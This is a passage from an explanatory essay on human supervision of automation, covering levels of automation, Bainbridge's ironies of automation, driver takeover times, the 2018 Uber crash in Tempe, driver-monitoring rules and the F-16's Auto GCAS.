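**Analysing it.** The computer projects both paths forward. The eastbound aircraft reaches the crossing point after 10 minutes and the northbound one after 10.5. They are closest at 10.25 minutes, when one is 2 miles past the crossing and the other is 2 miles short of it. The distance between them is then √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 miles, so the tool reports a conflict. But if an unexpected headwind slows the northbound aircraft by 5%, the two pass 5.8 miles apart and there is no conflict. A tool looking ten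 minutes ahead must therefore either warn about some pairs that would have passed safely or miss some real conflicts.

**Deciding.** At level 2, the tool lists possible turns, speeds and altitudes. At level 4, it recommends that the northbound aircraft descend 1,000 feet. The controller may have just heard another pilot report severe turbulence at that altitude, and ten minutes is plenty of time to choose something else.

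**Acting.** The controller can read the instruction over the radio, or approve a message that the computer then sends to the cockpit by data link (level 5). At level 6, the computer would send the message unless the controller objected in time.

The model leaves designers to choose the right levels. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted them to look first at the effects on the person, and then at how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision would do. Parasuraman's *Designing automation for human use* (2000) concentrates on four effects on people: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency (checking the automation too little) and loss of skill. A tool that points out conflicts between aircraft looks safer by these tests than one that also resolves them, because controllers can look at the two aircraft and judge the warning for themselves, and they still practise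 finding solutions. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) warned that controllers who came to rely on a computer's advice might get worse at resolving conflicts.

The National Research Council also identified several motives behind the pressure to automate, including safety, lower staffing costs and a wish to support the controller. These aims can conflict. A tool that lets one controller do the work of two saves money, but if it fails, that controller has twice the traffic to manage.

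Airliners carry their own collision avoidance system, TCAS, for conflicts that controllers fail to resolve. Inagaki analyses it in the same four stages. TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft and works out their positions from the replies. It then calculates whether any is a threat and tells the pilot to climb or descend, after coordinating opposite manoeuvres with the other aircraft's TCAS. This happens 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and the pilot should respond within 5 seconds. TCAS cannot fly the manoeuvre itself, whereas some combat aircraft have a system that pulls up automatically to avoid the ground. In July 2002, two airliners collided over southern Germany after TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, and both descended.

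### Where the cost of failure rises

The four-stage model does not specify how far along the stages designers can automate before people struggle to take over from a failed computer. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on this question, in fields such as aviation and industrial process control. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers counted a design as more automated if the computer had a higher level of automation within a stage or also took on a later stage.

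Few of the experiments had reported the size of their effects. The researchers therefore ranked the designs in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results in the same way, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. Ignoring ties, their measure, Kendall's tau, is:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The coefficient τ ranges from 1, when every increase in automation goes with a better result, to −1, when every increase goes with a worse one. For example, three designs can be compared in three pairs. If the more automated design did better in two pairs and worse in the third, τ = (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33.

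More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (average τ = 0.51 across 16 experiments), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (average τ = −0.34 across nine experiments). People also tended to know less about the situation when more was automated (−0.29), although two of the 11 experiments that measured this found the opposite. The results for workload were too mixed to show much.

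Performance after a breakdown worsened most when the computer went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared designs on either side of that boundary, average τ was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and her colleagues suggest that people who choose their own actions stay familiar with the situation and so are better prepared to take over.

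The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because only two of those six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and two of the meta-analysis's authors had worked on both. Most of the 18 experiments also used students rather than trained operators. More generally, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether anyone can use experimental data to predict how people will perform in a reasonably complex system. They would prefer to study complex workplaces and draw design principles from them.

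Even if the effect is strong, whether to automate the decision also depends on how often the computer fails. Suppose controllers mishandle 20 of every 100,000 conflicts when a tool only points conflicts out. When it also suggests solutions, they mishandle 10, but they depend on it so much that they also mishandle half the conflicts in which it fails. If it fails once in 10,000 conflicts, that adds 5 mistakes, for a total of 15, and the suggestions are still worth having. If it fails once in 1,000, that adds 50, for a total of 60, and controllers would do better without the suggestions.

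### Dividing the work by uncertainty

Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, proposes dividing the work by the kind of thinking each task requires. She takes the categories of skills, rules and knowledge from the engineer Jens Rasmussen and adds expertise. The more uncertain the situation, the further a person has to move from skills towards expertise, and the stronger the case for involving a person.

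Skill-based tasks are practised movements that correct an error, such as bringing an aircraft back to its set altitude. Computers are good at these as long as their sensors are reliable. People find it hard to concentrate for more than 20 or 30 minutes, and their muscles take about half a second to respond. Driverless mining trucks repeat their routes so exactly that they wear ruts in the road, so engineers have to program in some variation.

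Rule-based tasks involve following a procedure, such as the checklist for an engine warning light. A computer will carry out the steps more consistently than a pilot, but someone or something first has to choose the right checklist. Cummings sees a significant opportunity for people and computers to do these tasks better together than either could alone. For example, a route planner can find the quickest path instantly, but it may send a driver towards an accident that isn't in its data.

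In knowledge-based tasks, no procedure fits, so the person has to reason from an understanding of how things work. Cummings's example is the captain of Flight 1549 choosing the Hudson over a runway, while the Airbus's computers helped keep the aircraft steady in the glide. People become experts by doing this under very different conditions. By that standard, a pilot who has handled many failures is more of an expert than one with the same number of hours and no failures. Computers can still help with these tasks by searching and filtering information. In one experiment she cites, an operator controlling several robots in a search task got results up to 50% better by coaching the automation than by leaving it alone.

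Machine learning has moved some of these boundaries since 2014. Cummings wrote that following a traffic officer's gestures would be extremely difficult for a driverless car, but a 2019 Waymo video shows one doing it. She described computer vision as immature, citing an image-recognition system whose 15.8% accuracy then counted as a breakthrough. Driverless taxis now recognise pedestrians and cyclists well enough to carry passengers in city traffic. Engineers could train the software on examples without understanding how drivers do this. That removes one of the obstacles Fitts described in 1962, when he assumed that automating a human skill required a mathematical model of it.

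The change is clearest for perception, and in places where companies have collected a lot of data. Cummings also asked whether a computer could recognise something it had never seen before, and more examples of ordinary traffic don't show whether it can. In her scheme, unpredictable software is a source of uncertainty, so a learned system may need more supervision in one respect and less in another. She offers the scheme to help engineers ask better questions, and does not measure where one kind of task ends and the next begins.

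### Letting authority depend on the time left

The best division of work can also change from one second to the next. A person who does a task better than the computer when fresh may do it worse after ten hours, or when there are only two seconds to act. Inagaki therefore argues for adaptive allocation, in which the computer and the person exchange tasks during operation. The trigger can be an event, such as an alarm, or a measurement, such as signs that the driver has stopped steering.

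His main example is an engine failure during take-off. Before each flight, the crew look up a decision speed, called V1. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should brake to a stop. At or above V1, the pilot should continue the take-off, because the aircraft may not be able to stop before the end of the runway.

Suppose V1 is 140 knots and the aircraft gains 4 knots every second. For simplicity, assume it keeps accelerating at that rate after the alert. The pilot needs 2 seconds to begin braking, and a computer needs 0.3. The table applies Inagaki's four phases to these invented figures.

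| Speed when the alert sounds | Time left before V1 | Who can start braking in time | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 knots | 12.5 seconds | Pilot or computer | Pilot |
| 130 knots | 2.5 seconds | Computer, or a pilot who doesn't hesitate | Depends on the circumstances |
| 136 knots | 1 second | Computer only | Depends on the circumstances |
| 139.5 knots | About 0.1 seconds | Neither | Computer |

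Inagaki derived the last column by comparing expected losses, meaning the loss from each kind of mistake multiplied by its probability. The possible mistakes were stopping for no reason, taking off when the aircraft should have stopped, and braking so late that the aircraft ran off the runway. He assumed that the alert might be false and that the pilot might misjudge it or hesitate. A hesitating pilot could trust the alert and treat the engine as failed, or distrust it and treat the engine as working.

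Some invented figures show why the answer reverses. Suppose a needless stop does 1 unit of harm, a wrongly continued take-off 10 and a runway overrun 100, and that 30 of every 100 alerts are false. At 90 knots, a computer that obeys every alert makes 30 needless stops, for 30 units of harm. A pilot who recognises 20 of the false alerts but also dismisses one real failure makes 10 needless stops and one bad take-off, for a total of 20. The pilot does better because there is time to use judgement.

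At 139.5 knots, judging whether the alert is correct no longer helps, because nobody can begin braking before V1. The right choice is to continue whether or not the engine has failed. A computer that always continues makes no mistakes, while a pilot who tries to stop in 2 cases out of 100 causes two overruns, a loss of 200 units. Inagaki found that in this phase, a pilot who distrusts the alert when in doubt does at least as well as one who trusts it.

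Inagaki and his colleagues used a simulator of a twin-engine aircraft to test whether better information makes the transfer of authority unnecessary. The display showed "Go" or "Abort" instead of reporting an engine failure, so the pilot no longer had to work out what the alert meant. In theory, the pilot and the computer then do equally well in the last phase. The messages helped people decide correctly, but some overruns still happened when the person had full authority. None happened when the computer could take over and continue the take-off.

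Inagaki added a level 6.5 to the ten-level scale to make such interventions less surprising. At this level, the computer announces what it is about to do and does it at once, with no time for a veto. He also compared levels in a computer simulation in which a car braked harder than the cruise control of the car behind could match. An alert alone (level 4) led to significantly more accidents than automatic emergency braking, whether the computer first gave the driver time to respond (level 6) or braked as it sounded the alert (level 6.5).

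The take-off analysis covers only one emergency, an engine failure that may or may not be real. Pilots may also stop above V1 if they believe the aircraft cannot fly, for instance because its controls have jammed. A computer that had taken over to continue the take-off would need to detect that the aircraft cannot fly, or let the pilot overrule it.

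## Can a person supervise automation that rarely fails?

Being able to overrule a computer helps only if the person notices when the computer is wrong. The driver of a partially automated car has to notice mistakes while the computer steers, brakes and accelerates, perhaps after hundreds of miles without one. Research and accident investigations suggest that many people do this badly, and that they can get worse at it as the automation improves.

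### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) sets out the problem in five pages, and researchers still cite it. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from the cockpit.

Her argument starts with the leftover method of dividing the work, in which designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate all they can and leave the rest to the operator. The remaining tasks usually include watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

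Operators need practice to take over, and automation deprives them of it. When experienced plant operators change a setting by hand, they make few adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level. Beginners overshoot and have to correct themselves. An expert who has only watched for a few years may perform like a beginner, and may not know whether the fault or a clumsy correction is making the process behave oddly. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has already gone wrong.

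The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over at once has no time to do this.

After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer watch effectively for something that hardly ever happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Operators also cannot check each decision in real time, because the computer was installed to decide faster than a person and take more into account. At best, they can judge whether the results look acceptable.

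Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the most spending on training. Simulators help, but trainers cannot simulate a fault nobody has thought of, so they have to teach general strategies. She preferred automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and an automatic response to any failure that develops within seconds. A person can serve as the backup if the process can safely be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening.

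The paper draws on earlier studies and contains no new experiment. It explains why a supervisor's performance should fall, but does not estimate by how much or assess whether the benefits of automation outweigh the loss.

### When better automation gains nothing

The size of the loss matters. Suppose a car's automation makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 99% of them. The driver misses 1 in 100, so one mistake goes uncaught every 100,000 miles.

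Engineers then make the automation ten times more reliable, so it makes one mistake every 10,000 miles. The driver now trusts it more, watches less and catches only 90% of its mistakes. One mistake in ten goes uncaught, which is still one every 10,000 × 10 = 100,000 miles, so the drive is more comfortable but no safer.

In general, if engineers cut the automation's mistakes to a tenth, the car becomes safer only if the share of mistakes the driver misses grows less than tenfold. The table gives examples with different invented figures.

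| Miles per mistake | Share the driver catches | Miles per uncaught mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 95% | 200,000 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 80% | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 1,000,000 |

The last row is the best argument for continuing to improve the automation. A car whose automation makes a mistake only once in a million miles is safer than any other in the table, even with the driver asleep. The danger is greatest at intermediate levels of reliability, when drivers stop watching but the automation still needs supervision.

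Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would see the first system make a mistake about once a month, which is a regular reminder to pay attention. They would see the second make one about once a year, so they could easily own the car for months before seeing it go wrong.

### Why supervisors miss failures

Several mechanisms can make a supervisor miss a failure or respond badly to it, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

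**Falling vigilance.** Bainbridge took her half-hour limit from experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth in the 1940s. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and reported the rare double steps. They began to miss more of these within the first half-hour. Many later laboratory studies have found the same decline, so the evidence for it is strong. However, watching a road is less monotonous than watching Mackworth's dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply exactly to drivers.

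**Loss of situation awareness.** A driver has situation awareness when they notice what matters around them, understand what it means and anticipate what will happen next. For example, a driver might see a parked car's front wheels turned outwards, realise the car may pull out, and get ready to brake. Researchers can measure situation awareness by freezing a simulator and asking the driver what was on the road, or by tracking where the driver looks.

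Automation often reduces situation awareness, but De Winter and colleagues point to several studies in which drivers were more aware of their surroundings with automation than without it. This can happen when drivers are motivated or have an incentive to stay attentive, probably because a driver who doesn't have to steer or control the speed has more time and attention for looking around. It is difficult to keep drivers that motivated on an ordinary commute, when no experimenter is watching.

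**Mode confusion.** Most automation has several modes, and an action that is right in one can be wrong in another. In January 2013, the ferry *Seastreak Wall Street* hit a pier in Manhattan and injured about 80 people. The propulsion system did not respond to the controls as the captain expected because he had not realised it was in backup mode. A car driver might let go of the wheel, believing the computer is steering, when only the cruise control is on.

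Mode confusion is more likely when a system has many modes or can change mode by itself. Accident investigators have found it in aircraft, on ships and in the control room at Three Mile Island. These cases show that mode confusion can cause accidents, but not how often it does.

A driver who overtrusts the automation decides that watching is unnecessary, whereas a tired driver may want to keep watching and fail. De Winter and colleagues describe a simulator experiment in which people braked later in an emergency if the automation had worked perfectly until then than if it had failed half the time. In another experiment, operators of a simulated spacecraft's life support system were more likely to follow bad advice from the computer if they seldom checked the underlying readings. Accident reports often describe the same behaviour, which makes overtrust one of the better-supported mechanisms.

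People can also trust automation too little. If a warning system gives too many false alarms, drivers may ignore it or switch it off. Drivers may also use the extra safety to take more risks. In a simulator, people drove faster with adaptive cruise control than without it.

**Loss of skill.** Bainbridge's claim that operators lose skills they don't use is plausible, but De Winter and colleagues found little experimental evidence for it in automation. A good experiment would need one group to avoid manual control for a long time while a similar group kept using it, and few pilots or drivers would agree to that. In one simulator study, short-haul pilots, who land more often, flew better by hand than long-haul pilots. But the two groups flew different types of aircraft, which may explain some of the difference.

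In a laboratory experiment published in 1958, 300 people practised keeping a model aeroplane level and pointing straight ahead, then took a break of between a day and two years. Those who had stayed away for a year or two performed worse when they returned, but recovered in about 15 minutes. A driver going back to manual driving for the afternoon has time to recover like this, but one who has three seconds to avoid a lorry does not. Other studies suggest that people forget the steps of a procedure sooner than they forget how to steer.

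### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system. An operator sat alone at the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency. The system had been driving for about 19 minutes before the crash.

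The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and from a camera facing the operator.

| Seconds before impact | What the computer did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drove at 44 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object | Kept looking down |
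| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Kept looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would continue along the next lane | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as unknown and partly in its path; planned to steer round her | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle directly in its path, too late to steer round; held back emergency braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
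| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Had not yet responded |
| 0.02 | Gave up control at 39 mph | Turned the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | No longer in control | Braked |

The computer detected Herzberg early enough but could not work out where she was going. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, although its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and operators had reported people doing so.

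Uber had programmed the one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms. During that second, the computer could check the hazard and the operator could take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. It did so a second later, 0.2 seconds before the impact. Even then, the computer would not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if it could avoid a collision altogether, not if it could only make one less severe.

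The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 m away and travelling at about 20 m/s. An operator who needed 1.5 seconds to react would have covered 30 m before braking. Tempe police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in a further 22 m, well short of Herzberg. She becomes visible in the dashboard video only about two seconds before impact, too late for an operator to stop the car, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see considerably further than the video shows.

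The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. Uber's rules told her to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake. The company had a camera that could have shown whether she did, but rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency" and faulted Uber for failing to guard against it.

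Uber had removed two other safeguards. Less than five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). It also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving, partly because the radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with those systems switched on and no response from the driver. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but in independent track tests by Thatcham Research in Britain, the standard car also avoided a dummy or slowed considerably.

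This was one crash, with an experimental system and a particularly distracted operator, so it is weak evidence of how often supervisors fail. But it shows how much a design can depend on a supervisor whom nobody is checking. Uber later put a second operator back in the car, monitored operators' attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

### How long it takes to take over

In Tempe, the operator had about one second between looking up and the impact. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies to find how long drivers usually need to take over. It defined takeover time as the interval between a warning or a critical event on the road and the driver's first response, such as braking, steering or pressing a button.

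The studies included 4,556 participants and reported 520 average times for different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. A car at 30 m/s travels about 82 m in that time. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments, which is better evidence of what caused the differences.

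| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| Receiving a request to take over | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Doing a visual task without holding a device | 0.29 seconds slower |

Drivers also responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request, although only a few studies had compared the two. Age made no consistent difference.

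A fast takeover isn't necessarily a safe one. A driver who looks up at an alarm, sees a stopped lorry and swerves within a second might hit a motorcyclist in the next lane, while one who takes four seconds and checks the mirror might change lane safely. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer to respond when they had more time available, and used the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their position. Fast responses tended to happen in urgent situations, and several studies found that such responses could involve dangerously hard braking or steering. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommended giving drivers more time, for example with sensors that see further ahead, instead of trying to make them react faster.

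The average is also a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. A driver who has fallen asleep might need far longer than 2.72 seconds, and the averages left out participants who never responded. Response times varied more between drivers in conditions with slower averages. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt, and many tested the same people repeatedly, which makes people respond faster. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues did not propose a safe minimum. Earlier reviews had suggested that less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver and that 10 seconds seems adequate.

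Partial automation may give no warning, because the computer may not detect its own mistake. The driver then has to notice the problem before starting to take over.

### What crashes show about partial automation

In July 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), published studies of insurance claims and police-reported crashes involving Nissan and BMW cars. They found that automatic emergency braking and similar systems prevented crashes, but found no convincing evidence that adding partial automation prevented more. Nissans with partial automation did crash less often than those without it, but the difference also appeared on slower roads, where drivers would seldom have used it. Other differences between the cars or their owners may therefore explain the lower crash rate.

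These records show which cars had the system but not whether it was on at the time. A modest benefit or harm on motorways could go undetected among the miles people drove manually. The studies are therefore good evidence against a large safety benefit from those systems, but they don't show that partial automation causes crashes.

In April 2024, NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that had covered 956 reported crashes. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes that NHTSA could analyse in detail, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds. The agency concluded that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. It analysed only crashes, so the figures do not show how often attentive drivers prevented one.

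Tesla's newer partial automation system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also drives in cities. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after 58 reports of traffic violations by cars using the system, including driving through red lights. Opening an investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

The two BlueCruise crashes that the NTSB investigated happened eight days apart in 2024, and both involved Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, both cars hit stationary vehicles at motorway speed. On 24 February, one struck a Honda stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. The NTSB reports that a witness had just changed lanes to avoid the same Honda. On 3 March, the other hit two stopped cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia,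 killing both their drivers. Collision Repair Mag reports that neither the Mach-E drivers nor their cars braked or steered before the collisions.

Overtrust only partly explains these crashes. The NTSB found that the driver in Philadelphia failed to respond because of alcohol impairment. The hazard there was also hard to avoid, since a driver ahead swerved round the stopped cars but then lost control and hit a barrier. Still, a drunk driver is a foreseeable user of a system that makes driving feel easy, and an especially poor backup for it.

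### Keeping the driver attentive

Many cars measure small forces on the steering wheel to check whether the driver is paying attention. This method is cheap, but a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone, or hang a weight on it. Other cars use a camera to track the driver's head and eyes. A camera can detect that a driver is looking down, but not that a driver facing the road is thinking about something else.

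If the driver seems inattentive, the car usually shows a message first, then adds a sound or vibration. Some cars slow to a stop if the driver still does not respond. Some also have a lockout, which prevents a driver who repeatedly ignores the warnings from using the automation for a while. Train drivers have long worked with a similar device, which applies the brakes unless they press a pedal or button at intervals. They can learn to do this out of habit, so a response doesn't prove that they are alert.

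In tests by the American Automobile Association in 2022, drivers deliberately stopped watching the road. Cars with cameras warned them sooner and more persistently than cars that monitored only the steering wheel, but the drivers could fool both types for a time. BlueCruise also uses a camera, yet Carscoops reports that the NTSB found its monitoring inadequate. How well a camera works therefore depends on the rules for what counts as inattention and what the car does about it.

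Drivers also adapt to warnings. In an IIHS study published in September 2024, 14 drivers used Autopilot for about a month. As they gained experience, they responded in time to stop the warnings from escalating, but they also did more things unrelated to driving and took their hands off the wheel again sooner. If the study had counted only escalated warnings, these drivers would have appeared to become more attentive. Fourteen people using one system are too few to show how most drivers behave.

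In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems, including their monitoring, warnings and lockouts. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The ratings assess the systems' design, not whether better safeguards reduce crashes. Tesla had strengthened Autopilot's warnings through a recall of about 2 million cars in December 2023, but NHTSA opened another investigation in April 2024, partly because some updated cars had crashed.

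UN Regulation 171, which came into force in September 2024, sets rules for partial automation in countries that apply it, including those of the European Union. The system must monitor whether the driver is engaged, give increasingly strong warnings if not, and help bring the car to a stop if the driver does not respond. It must also lock out a driver who repeatedly or persistently fails to pay attention. The United States has no equivalent federal standard. After the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB recommended performance standards for partial automation, better detection of distraction and changes to BlueCruise to reduce excessive speeding.

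Bainbridge advised against making automation fail more often on purpose to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, and for the same reason the FAA encourages airlines to let pilots fly manually when conditions allow. Some researchers would go further in cars and have the driver and computer steer together throughout the trip.

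Lockouts may motivate drivers to keep watching, because inattentive drivers can lose a convenient feature. The studies in which automation improved drivers' awareness suggest that motivation can make a difference. But a lockout can respond only to inattention that the car detects, so a driver who stares at the road without taking anything in may never trigger it.

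## When should the computer be able to overrule the person?

A driver who has stopped watching the road may respond too late to a warning, and a pilot who has fainted won't respond at all. In these cases, a computer can prevent an accident only if it can act without the person's permission. But a computer with that power can also intervene by mistake, so designers have to decide how strong the evidence of danger must be and how long the computer should wait before acting.

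### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that a hazard is real, L the loss if nobody does anything, and C the cost of a needless intervention. For simplicity, assume that an intervention always works and costs nothing when the hazard is real. The expected loss is then pL if the computer does nothing and (1 − p)C if it intervenes. It should intervene when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as:

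p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a needless emergency stop does 1 unit of harm and hitting a lorry does 999. The computer should then brake whenever the probability of a collision is above 1/1,000, even if it is 99% sure that the object ahead is harmless. If a needless intervention is as bad as the accident, the computer should act only when the accident is more likely than not.

The formula doesn't determine when the computer should act. Suppose that in one of 10,000 steep dives in fighter aircraft, the pilot has lost consciousness. Five seconds before the last moment for a safe recovery, the computer cannot tell that pilot from the others, so p is 1 in 10,000, below the threshold of 1/1,000. Just before the last moment, 9,998 pilots have already pulled up. Of the remaining two, one is about to pull up and the other is unconscious, so p is now 1 in 2. A computer that waits this long saves the same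 pilot as one that acts early, but needlessly interrupts only one pilot instead of 9,999.

The computer should therefore overrule the person only at the last moment when a safe recovery is still possible. Inagaki's take-off example has a similar deadline at V1, the speed above which the aircraft can no longer stop on the runway.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) defines the deadline for intervening with two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state in which nothing has gone wrong yet. The safe set contains only those from which the vehicle can still avoid an accident. A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph is in the constraint set, because it hasn't hit anything, but it has already left the safe set. A "safety filter" modifies or replaces any command that would take the vehicle out of the safe set, and passes on all others unchanged.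 It works the same way whether the commands come from a person or another computer.

### A fighter that pulls itself up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. They may be disoriented in cloud, concentrating on a target, or unconscious because a hard turn drained blood from their brain. The US Air Force had 34 such crashes in F-16s between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people, according to DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012). Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths and 26% of aircraft losses to this kind of crash, although the Air Force Research Laboratory has put the share of aircraft losses at roughly half.

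Engineers first tried six different warning systems on the F-16, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change, programme manager Amy Burns told Air Force Magazine. Unconscious pilots could not respond, and the warnings often came so early that conscious pilots ignored them or switched the systems off.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force began installing in F-16s in 2014, takes control from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital terrain map. In flight, the system uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on the map, scans the terrain ahead and reduces it to a profile of the highest points. It keeps recalculating the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. When that path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the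 force of gravity) and hands control back once the aircraft is clear. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), none of this uses machine learning.

To find out how long the collision avoidance system could wait before taking over, engineers asked test pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that this gave the engineers a "nuisance budget", the time between the point when pilots would no longer consider a recovery premature and the point when the hardest possible recovery would just clear the ground.

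Burns said that pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds to impact. Her team set Auto GCAS to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained, which is too short for a pilot to react but long enough for a computer.

The designers ranked their requirements, and preventing collisions came last. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, gives the order:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put them in danger.
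2. **Do not interfere.** It must let the pilot fly low, use weapons and fly in close formation.
3. **Prevent collisions.** It must manoeuvre automatically to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

Under this ranking, the system may miss a few crashes if preventing them would mean interrupting normal flying. Lyons and colleagues say it was designed to prevent up to 98% of the accidents in the historical record. A version that pulled up earlier might prevent a few more, but not if pilots switched it off, as they had done with the warnings.

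Pilots also insisted on having the final say. According to the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, engineers on an early test programme let the pilot override the system at all times, but reversed that decision after extensive testing. The version in service nevertheless lets the pilot stop a recovery at any point or turn the system off. As a recovery approaches, two arrow-shaped symbols move towards each other on the display, so the pilot shouldn't be surprised. Pilots can also add to the manoeuvre. One of the first pilots the system saved pulled 7 g and levelled out about 1,300 feet higher than the autopilot would have alone.

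### What Auto GCAS has and hasn't prevented

In May 2016, a student pilot fainted in a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona. Hobbs and colleagues describe how his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, ordered him three times to recover, at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet, and the cockpit warning sounded. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student told Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, that he woke to the sound of his instructor's voice and began to pull up, but the system had already taken over.

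By Shapiro's count, that was the fourth life saved. The system had saved eight pilots and seven aircraft by September 2018, according to Aviation Today (2018), and 11 pilots and 10 aircraft after a save in July 2020, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The laboratory's later summary, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 13 and 12, which the head of the company's Israeli division still cited as the minimum in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The laboratory's figure may be one save behind.

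These counts come from organisations that developed the system, and counting a save means judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. That seems very likely for the unconscious student, but a pilot who was already pulling up might have survived anyway. Still, both counts already exceed the 10 lives the Air Force had projected the system would save over the F-16's remaining service life.

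FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* states that Auto GCAS has cut F-16 deaths from such crashes to zero, but that cannot be true of the whole fleet. In December 2020, an F-16 pilot became disoriented at night over Michigan, dived into a forest and died. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) found that his aircraft did not have Auto GCAS. It did have a ground warning, but this relied on a radar altimeter under the fuselage, which cannot measure height when the aircraft is in an extreme attitude, so the warning was unavailable in the kind of dive he was in.

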